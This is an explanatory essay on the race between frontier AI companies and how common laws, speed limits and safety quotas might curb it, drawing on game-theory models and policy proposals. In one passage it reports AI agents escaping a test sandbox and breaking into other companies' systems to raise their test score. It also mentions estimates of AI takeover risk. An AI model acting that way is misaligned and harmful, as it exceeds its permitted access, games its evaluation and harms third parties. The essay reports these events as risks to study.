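# Competition between AI developers in democracies, and how a common legal framework might manage it

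## What is the race between AI companies, and what would a common legal framework do about it?

Several companies, most of them American, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Each watches its rivals when deciding how thoroughly to test its models, when to sell them and how fast to build the next ones. Many people inside and outside these companies fear that the rivalry makes each company hastier than it would be if the others held back too. One proposed remedy is a common legal framework, a single set of standards and laws that binds every such company in a jurisdiction, so that a careful company does not lose ground to a less careful one.

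### Who competes, and for what

The leading competitors in December 2026 are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, which makes the Grok models and belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Smaller firms such as Mistral in Paris and Thinking Machines in San Francisco also train advanced models. Nvidia mainly sells the chips on which the others train, but it deals with the US government alongside them. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as signatories of a voluntary agreement on safety practices of September 29, 2026. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek compete for some of the same customers, but American or European law cannot direct how they train their models in China.

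A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers have used computing power as a rough proxy. Under *California SB 53* (2025), the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. A company that found a way to train a leading model with far less computing power would fall outside the legal definition, so it is sensible that a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year.

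AI companies compete for customers, capital, staff and the lead in capability, and success in one helps with the rest. A better model wins customers, growing revenue draws investors, and the investors' money pays for the chips and researchers that the next model needs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, describes "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". The companies also compete for star researchers, sometimes offering them pay packages worth millions of dollars.

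A lead in capability has become more valuable because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described the possible end point in a company post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), writing that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it". Part of this has already happened. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, and the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If AI speeds up work on the next model, whoever is ahead may pull further ahead, and a delay of a few months does more harm to a company's position than it used to. It is uncertain whether a lead really compounds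 like this, since rivals can copy methods and hire away staff, but companies that believe it does will feel pressure to keep up either way.

### How competition can lower care

The same problem occurs on a small scale at sports matches. When one spectator stands up to see better, the people behind can no longer see, so they stand up too. Eventually everyone is standing, less comfortable than before and with no better view. Anyone who sits down alone sees even less. Economists call this a collective action problem, a situation in which each person's sensible choice leaves the whole group worse off. The blocked view is an externality, a harm that one party's choice imposes on others and that it does not bear itself.

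AI development can have both features. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked testing environment and reached the open internet. They then broke into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Neither company had any say in how OpenAI ran that test. A similar escape by more capable agents could harm the public at large.

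A race dynamic is a situation in which each competitor moves faster or takes more risk because it suspects its rivals may do so, even if it has not seen them do it. When companies lower their safety effort to keep up with one another, the result is called a race to the bottom, a phrase more often used for governments that cut taxes and regulations to attract business. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios likened their position to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The statement is good evidence that people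 inside the companies feel the pressure, but weaker evidence of how much it has reduced their safety effort.

Competition can also improve safety. In a race to the top, good safety practice wins staff, customers or reputation, so rivals copy it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made this the company's strategy, and he explains how it works in hiring in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He still calls the race to the bottom "very real", and he admits to a tension in his own approach, because a company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices when it leads, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. Recruits and customers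 can also only reward what they notice, so the mechanism should work better for a published policy than for an undisclosed amount of computing power given to safety research.

### Why one government changes the problem

States that agree to slow down must trust or inspect one another, and no court can force a great power to keep its word. Companies in the same country, however, are subject to a legislature that can write one rule for all of them, regulators who can demand documents and inspect premises, and courts that can fine a company that breaks the rule or order it to stop.

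A common legal framework would depend heavily on penalties. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. A credible penalty gives a company that is tempted to cut corners a reason not to. It also reassures a careful company, which can hold back without having to guess whether its rivals will do the same.

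In the United States, the practical obstacles look small because the law would have to bind so few companies. The government already deals with them as a group. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported in December that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. That agreement was voluntary, and reaching one is much easier than passing a law the companies oppose. Still, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged in its August 2026 proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, that the US government could require its companies to slow frontier development at once, with almost no preparation.

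Anthropic is based in the United States and Mistral in France, so no single legislature governs both at home. US law reaches all five of the leading developers, while the European Union can regulate Mistral as a home company but can reach the American companies mainly through what they sell in Europe. A framework for all the democracies would need matching laws in several places, or would have to rely on American law for most of its effect.

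### The proposal of January 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI systems that outperform the best human experts in most fields, Amodei argued that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company held back, its rivals would finish the work almost as soon. He added that even if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no means of enforcement that could persuade them to stop.

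He did see room for "a slight moderation". Democracies would deny authoritarian states chips and chipmaking equipment, delaying those states' progress towards powerful AI by a few years. The democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully while keeping a comfortable lead. The race between AI companies within democracies, he said, "can then be handled under the umbrella of a common legal framework", through "a mixture of industry standards and regulation".

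The chip controls come first in this argument because they create the time that the companies are to use. How much of their lead over China the democracies can safely give up is a separate dispute. Amodei does not explain why the buffer needs a law to protect it, but the reason is that all the companies share it. If three of them are two years ahead of their foreign rivals and nothing binds them, any one can use those two years to get ahead of the other two, and the extra time does not make development more careful.

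A technical standard is an agreed written specification of how to build, test or manage something. Engineers and companies usually write it, and following it is voluntary unless a law requires it. Companies also come under pressure to follow a standard when customers and courts treat doing so as the mark of proper care.

In January, Amodei predicted that the commercial race would intensify and make it harder for companies to work on the danger of AI systems acting against their makers' intentions. He called legislation "the only solution" but wanted to start with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to disclose their safety practices and exempt smaller companies. He favored stronger rules only if stronger evidence of danger appeared, and warned that badly written ones could impose tests that waste time and improve nothing.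 He also conceded that American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and light regulation, which he blamed on the trillions of dollars at stake.

By September, Amodei had changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had been drastically accelerating AI research since about the summer and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misdirected agents might do. Under the heading "Democratic Coordination", he proposed that frontier developers in democratic countries establish common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. He added that some forms of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.

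He called this pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who writes on AI safety, comparing a pause to a foot on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to a car that already does 65 miles an hour. Not everyone separates the two, and the AI Futures Project's options for pacing begin with a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models.

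Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for the same customers. Lawfare recounts that he left OpenAI because he feared it did not take the downsides of AI seriously enough. Karpf accepts that the concern may be genuine but objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower one. Rivals have taken similar positions, which slightly weakens this objection. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay, and OpenAI had already argued that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, should settle the pace of AI. But a rule could benefit a company by preserving its lead or helping it catch up, so an executive's support is weak evidence that the rule is good.

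### Rules on care, release and speed

A legal framework could govern how carefully companies build their models, when they release them, or how fast capability grows. Public debate often fails to distinguish between these. Amodei emphasized disclosure in January, government control of releases in June, and speed in September. The five principles for legislation he published in November touch on all three.

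Rules on care set minimum standards for how developers work. They might require a developer to run certain tests for dangerous abilities, protect its models from theft, publish its findings or admit outside assessors. The AI Futures Project suggests that each company spend at least a quarter of its computing power on safety research and publish the results. Transparency laws are the mildest version, since they require a company to disclose how careful it is but largely let it decide how careful to be. Companies still compete beyond the minimum standards, and a rich developer can meet every requirement without slowing down.

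A rule on release would apply when a model is about to reach the public. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Frontier models would go through technical testing and auditing, and the government could block or reverse the release of one that fell short. But unlike an airliner in a hangar, an AI model can do a great deal of harm before anyone outside the company may use it. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. A developer can also use an unreleased model to help develop its successor, so even a strict rule on release might not affect recursive self-improvement.

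Rules on speed address that gap directly. The AI Futures Project suggests, for example, that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier to help with AI research, or that they devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers, which would leave less for building new models. Such rules affect the race most directly because they limit how fast companies can advance, which is what they compete on. They are also the bluntest, since they slow a developer even if its next model would have been safe. The group calls pace an imperfect proxy for risk and would prefer to limit risk itself if outside assessors could estimate it well enough.

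In practice, agreements on care and agreements on speed overlap. A demanding safety test takes months and so slows a company down, and a speed limit achieves little if companies waste the extra time. Amodei says this is why proposals to slow AI made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. The law, however, is likely to treat the two kinds of agreement very differently. Companies in many industries develop common tests with their competitors, but those that agree to hold back their products look like a cartel, and antitrust law, the law against agreements and conduct that restrict competition, exists to break up cartels. This is probably why Amodei wrote that some coordination would need the government's support.

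## Why do companies that fear the risks still hurry?

Suppose two companies each choose between developing a new model carefully and hurrying. The numbers below stand for what each outcome is worth to a company, counting profit, reputation and anything else its managers care about. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
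| **A hurries** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B is careful, company A gets a payoff of 3 by being careful and 5 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by hurrying. So A does better by hurrying whatever B does. B's payoffs are the same, so both hurry and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or misjudges the danger. A manager who fears the risks reaches the same conclusion, because holding back alone does not make the rival careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios compared the position of AI companies to it.

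Promises do not solve the problem, because each company gains by breaking its promise if the other keeps its own. An expected penalty above 2 can solve it by making care the better choice whatever the rival does, since hurrying gains a company 2 if its rival is careful (5 instead of 3) and 1 if its rival hurries (2 instead of 1). A penalty between 1 and 2 is too small, because each company would still hurry if it expected the other to be careful. The likely result is that one hurries while the other holds back.

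The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. If a regulator catches one offender in four, the fine must exceed 8, more than the 5 a company can earn by hurrying. If it catches one in two, a fine just above 4 is enough, so better inspection can replace larger fines. When the penalty deters both companies, neither pays it and each gets 3 instead of 2. A company may therefore sincerely want a law that restricts its own conduct.

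### The first formal model

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that was published as a journal article in 2016, began the formal work on AI races. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

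A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose that all n teams have the same safety level s and one of them lowers its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because who wins matters only if the AI works. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of n, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that formula gives 1 or more. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity and rises with µ, because a team gains less by cutting corners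 when skill matters more to who wins.

More surprisingly, knowledge can make the race more dangerous. With enmity at its maximum and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. But when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

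The model is deliberately simple. Each team chooses once, one team wins everything, and no team can respond to what its rivals do. AI companies release models every few months, share the market and watch one another, so the result about knowledge in particular may not apply to them.

### Would fewer companies be safer?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

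When there are more than a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Extra resources, such as computing power, always bring AGI sooner. With few companies, extra resources can also make AGI safer, because some go into safety, but past the critical number they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few companies.

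*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three authors, reaches a nearly opposite result about the number of competitors. In its model, a second competitor makes development much more reckless, but further competitors can make it less so, because slightly looser safeguards are less likely to decide who wins when a company has more rivals. The advantage from loosening safeguards is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of competitors, which is 0.25 for two, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. Two competitors are more dangerous than any other number when winning is worth fairly little compared with the harm of a catastrophe.

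The results differ because the models treat safety differently. In Polborn's model, the only downside of precautions is a weaker product. In the later model, safety and speed draw on a fixed pool of resources, and adding companies shifts more of it to speed. Both effects seem plausible for AI, so the models give only weak support for merging companies in the name of safety. In both models, having any rival at all makes a company less careful.

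In Polborn's model, the least careful competitor sets the risk for everyone, and the others gain nothing by being more careful. In equilibrium, where no competitor gains by changing course alone, all adopt the same safeguards, and the preferences of the most reckless one determine how strict those can be. A voluntary agreement among four careful companies would therefore achieve little if a less careful fifth stayed outside.

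### Is it really a prisoner's dilemma?

In the payoff table, a company that hurries against a careful rival keeps its 5. But the disasters that AI executives say they fear would ruin the winner too. Suppose that if either company hurries, there is a probability q of a disaster that leaves both with 0, and that a second company's haste adds nothing to the danger. Hurrying against a careful rival is now worth 5 × (1 − q), which falls below 3 once q exceeds 40%. At q = 50%, the payoffs are:

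| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **A hurries** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to be careful if B is careful, but still prefers to hurry if B hurries. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, and who each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other. Once both companies expect each other to be careful, or both expect each other to hurry, neither has a reason to change. The danger does not deter a company whose rival is already hurrying, because the company faces that danger whether or not it hurries too.

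This depends on whose haste creates the risk. If each company that hurries adds a separate risk, holding back makes everyone safer even when the rival hurries. With the numbers above, once the risk each company adds exceeds 50%, a company does better by holding back, whatever its rival does.

Those thresholds are high because the companies lose only their payoffs in a disaster. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, treats disaster as a loss that can be far larger than the gain from winning. If the loss equals the gain, the game becomes a stag hunt at a 50% risk of disaster. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold falls to 10%, and at 99 times, it falls to 1%. The essay concludes that an agreement to stop would not strictly need enforcement, as long as each side could check that the other was complying.

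The essay is too optimistic when applied to companies, because it assumes that a mutual pause has no downside. A company that pauses loses revenue and may lose its investors. It also cannot lose more than it owns, however many other people a disaster harms. Its managers may care about those people, but the company still does not bear all of the harm, so a risk that is too large for the public can still be worth taking for the company.

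Executives have described their position in terms that fit a stag hunt, in which each company would rather pause if all the others did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so", and Amodei agreed. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would want to keep going even if its rivals paused. Neither answer was binding, though, and supporting a pause that everyone joins is much easier than pausing first.

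The payoffs also change if buyers pay for safety. In the original table, a premium worth more than 2 to a careful company has the same effect as a penalty above 2 on a hasty one. A bank may well pay more for a model that does not leak its records. It has less reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect strangers, so I expect the market to reward reliability more than caution about disasters. Competition can also delay a launch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a company may hold back its own release to learn from a rival's whether the technology is safe.

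### How danger and secrecy affect the race

*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the level of danger at which it would stop even if its rival had already stopped. Each knows that if it stops at that level, the other will follow. But both may race forever, which makes disaster certain in the model, if news of a stop travels slowly enough or if each strongly suspects that its rival is the kind that never stops. Faster detection can even do harm at first, because it tempts each company to wait for the other to stop.

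*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), by the same economists, models two companies that can slow down and speed up again, which is closer to pacing. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of a company's top speed. Danger begins when the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, and it grows or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster ends both companies' profits.

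Whether the companies race depends on how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits (α), how strongly its rival's progress lowers them (β), and the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate of disaster they would face if they raced from the point where safety research had just kept up. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting pacing is not. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable, but unconditional racing is not. Between these two limits, either can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

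At low danger, companies race because they earn more by racing together than by pacing together, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. They therefore do not want a common rule, but the public may still need one, because the model includes lost profits and leaves out harm to anyone else. At intermediate danger, both companies would prefer to pace but can remain stuck in a race. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 1.5% less than if it had raced, which is enough to deter it from slowing. At high danger, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

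Faster safety research lowers both limits, which favours pacing. With g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But if safety research has fallen far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, so it keeps racing even when the danger is high. This is a reason to agree on pacing early.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because companies use new models internally before they release them. If a rival learns of a company's progress only after six months, then with g = ½ the company can secretly race for those six months and build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the rival can respond. At intermediate danger, companies can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an embedded evaluator, such as the evaluation group METR, report on unreleased models. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company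 with access like an employee's.

This seems to contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge raises the risk. In their model each team chooses once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. A company that can respond later can also use the knowledge to punish a rival that speeds up. The second situation better describes the AI industry, so I think the case for openness is stronger. But it still assumes two companies that agree about how dangerous their work is, and real companies disagree about this. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, has since tried to estimate how much a common rule would slow three competing companies.

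### How people behave in a simulated race

The models assume that companies follow their incentives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on what people actually do, in which 471 people recruited online were paired as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development, knowing what the other had done so far. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and unsafe development one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more immediately. Against a safe opponent, it earned 2.4 units, compared with 1 for safe development, and against an unsafe opponent, it earned 2, compared with 0.6.

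Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. But anyone who won or tied risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

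At the higher risks, two players who both hurried could expect to earn much less than two who both chose safety. If both always chose unsafe development, each could expect about 61 units in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group, compared with 59 if both always chose safe development. Yet players chose the unsafe option about as often at 90% as at 60%, contrary to the researchers' preregistered hypothesis. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% group later, and their regressions suggest that its players chose the unsafe option more often, although a caption in the paper states the opposite.

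The opponent's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. In its simpler version, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. In a separate analysis that allows for lasting differences between pairs, the link is weaker and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so some of it may come from pairs that tended to choose unsafe development throughout.

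The finding in the paper's title, that players who lag choose the unsafe option more often, has weaker support. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step that a player was behind. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113). After a round in which only the player had been unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers also examined these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, which makes a chance result more likely.

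A laboratory game can show how people respond to a rival when the experimenter sets the payoffs and sees every choice, but not how often companies behave that way. These players had a small online payment at stake and decided alone, while a company has billions at stake and answers to a board, employees, customers and courts. Unsafe choices in the game risked only the player's own earnings, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to other people. The experiment also cannot show that competition made anyone less careful, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group without one.

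## How much would a rule that binds every company slow the race?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies going through what may be the most dangerous stretch of AI development. It begins when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If each company chooses its own speed, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe along the way. Under the common rule that would be best for the three companies, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 5.8%.

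Only the figures for the common rule are results of the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from elsewhere and adjusted the model to reproduce them, so it estimates how much a rule would change a race of that length and danger.

### How speed and safety research affect the danger

Each company divides its computing power among three uses. In the race, 45% goes to serving customers, 50% to making models more capable and 5% to safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does. Better models also speed up research, so the same computing power yields progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. A racing company needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and 3 months to cover the second.

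Quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, and a company that slows down has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. Halving the share of computing power used for research from 50% to 25% therefore delays the finish only from 18 months to 22. To delay it to 69 months, the common rule has to cut the share to 0.06%. Research would still continue at that level. Computing power would grow almost 3,000-fold over the 69 months, so by the end 0.06% of it would exceed a company's entire stock at the start.

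Danger comes from running models of a given capability, which adds risk every month, and from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet, which adds risk with every step up. The hazard, meaning the rate at which a catastrophe strikes, is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

where F is capability, h is the danger of running models at that level, k is the danger of moving up from it, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5% level adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later level to 36% of what it would have been. Since three quarters of the danger in a full-speed race falls in the last three months, knowledge gained before then is worth a great deal.

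Slowing down also adds risk, because it leaves companies running dangerous models for longer. The case for a slower race therefore depends on safety research making progress in the extra time. In Gan's calibration, even a common rule would not slow anyone down if companies learned nothing from safety research.

### Why each company goes faster than the group would choose

At racing speed, one more month of delay by all three companies would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. Gan measures this as an 8.3% fall in cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) and calls it the value of a month. Companies accept a delay if the value of a month exceeds what they lose by waiting.

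If one rule sets the pace for everyone, a month's delay only postpones profits, which the model prices at 0.25%. A company that decides alone faces a much higher hurdle. Its own delay removes only a third of the danger that a delay by all three would remove, so it would need a value of 0.75% to wait even if there were nothing to win. There is also a prize, worth half of the industry's eventual value, that goes to one company. A year's lead over two level rivals raises a company's chance of winning it from 33% to 55%. The full hurdle is

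N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead shifts the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The companies keep racing until a month of delay is worth 33 times what it would have to be worth under a common rule.

Racing leaves all three companies worse off. One of them wins the prize whether they race or follow the common rule, so racing gains the group only earlier profits. The companies' combined expected value is more than three times as high under the rule as in the race, because they are much more likely to survive to collect the prize.

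Gan also asks whether the prize or the shared danger does more to speed up the race. Without the prize, companies would put 0.33% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 12%. If the prize remained but each company counted all the danger that its own research adds, they would put in 3.1%, and the risk would be 33%. The prize therefore accounts for 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule if it is removed first, 39% if it is removed second, and 65% on average. This is weak evidence about real companies, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put 50% of their computing power into capability research. By construction, the prize accounts for whatever speed the other motives do not explain.

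### One careful company, a safety quota and a speed limit

The model allows a comparison of a company that holds back alone with a rule that holds every company back equally. In each row below, one company fixes its research share and the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all have the same limit | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved alone |
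|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, and the restrained company causes only a third of the danger. If its rivals did not react when it nearly stopped, the risk would fall to about 61%. But with a better chance of winning the prize, each rival has more to lose and slows down a little, which lowers the risk further to 57%. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of a company's value, rivals would instead respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

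The restrained company's chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. A pledge by all three companies to slow down together would not hold.

A quota for safety research is weakened in a different way, because companies respond by racing faster. If every company must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk in the race falls from 75% to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on speed would cut it to 4.1%. The quota makes development safer at any given speed, but a month of delay then reduces the risk by less, while the prize is as attractive as before. The companies therefore raise their research share to 75%, all that the quota leaves them. Similarly, if safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at an unchanged speed, but the companies would race faster and bring it back up to 66%.

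Gan's model probably overstates this reaction. Its companies earn nothing from customers during the race, so they lose nothing by moving all the computing power that serves customers into research. A real company needs revenue to pay for its chips, so it would have to use some of its quota to serve customers, which would slow its research.

The next table compares the options. Gan reports the risks, and the finishing times of 16, 20 and 33 months follow from the model's formula.

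| Rule | Research share | Time to finish | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company limits itself to 0.06% | 35% (rivals) | 20 months (rivals) | 57% |
| All spend 25% on safety | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| All slow down, by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All limit research to 5% | 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| All adopt the best common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

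A speed limit reduces risk the most, but most of its advantage comes from a delay of more than four years, which a government worried about foreign rivals is unlikely to accept. A limit that causes a delay of at most one year leaves a risk of 47%, only slightly lower than under the safety quota. A speed limit and a safety quota work better together. The AI Futures Project's proposed minimums, 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety, would leave 5% for capability research. The risk should then be below the 40% in the table, which assumes that companies devote only 5% to safety.

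Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House accord, which commits companies to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In the model, the accord leaves each company's gain from hurrying essentially unchanged, and would do so even if it became law. Audits could still lower the risk by raising safety effort, as the quota does. But the model does not represent the audits themselves, so it cannot be used to estimate how much it would help for an auditor to catch a dangerous AI system before anyone used it.

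### How far to trust the numbers

The AI Futures Project explained how a government might cap the risk that companies take, using figures it offered "for the sake of example." It supposed that there were three frontier companies and that outside assessors expected a full-speed run to last a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposed that rules based on safety cases could reduce that chance to around 40%. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The group called itself highly uncertain about both the speed and the difficulty of the problem.

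Gan instead uses the 40% as the risk that would remain if companies paused for 12 months at the start while safety research continued. That choice sets the assumed rate at which safety knowledge grows, and so how much a delay helps. Nobody has measured that rate. If safety research is only three quarters as productive as assumed, racing companies put all the computing power they can into capability and the risk rises to 89%, compared with 7.4% under a common rule.

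At a starting risk of 25%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The best common research share is 0.72%, which implies a period of about 48 months. The prize then accounts for 44% of the gap on average, so the shared danger matters slightly more than the prize.

If the starting risk is below about 11.8%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race, because companies would devote more than half of their computing power to research even without a prize. This is a problem because the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites report median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the risk during a full-speed run should be higher than a general estimate, which includes futures without such a run. That is reasonable, but a reader who thinks the risk is 5% even at full speed can learn little from the paper's main figures.

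The fit also fails if the full-speed run would last less than about 13 months. Each month spent with dangerous models then adds so much risk that a company does better by almost stopping or by racing at full speed than by doing anything in between. Companies may still race hard in a shorter run. When Gan keeps the original strength of the contest and shortens the run to nine months, companies put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 77%.

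### What if every company published its findings at once?

In Gan's model, complete openness would slow the race as much as the best common rule. If every company published each capability finding immediately, all of them would be equally advanced, so none could win the prize by hurrying. Any company's research would also bring the finish closer, and raise the danger, for everyone in the same proportion. Each company would therefore weigh the full danger against the benefit of finishing sooner, and average research would fall to the same 0.06%.

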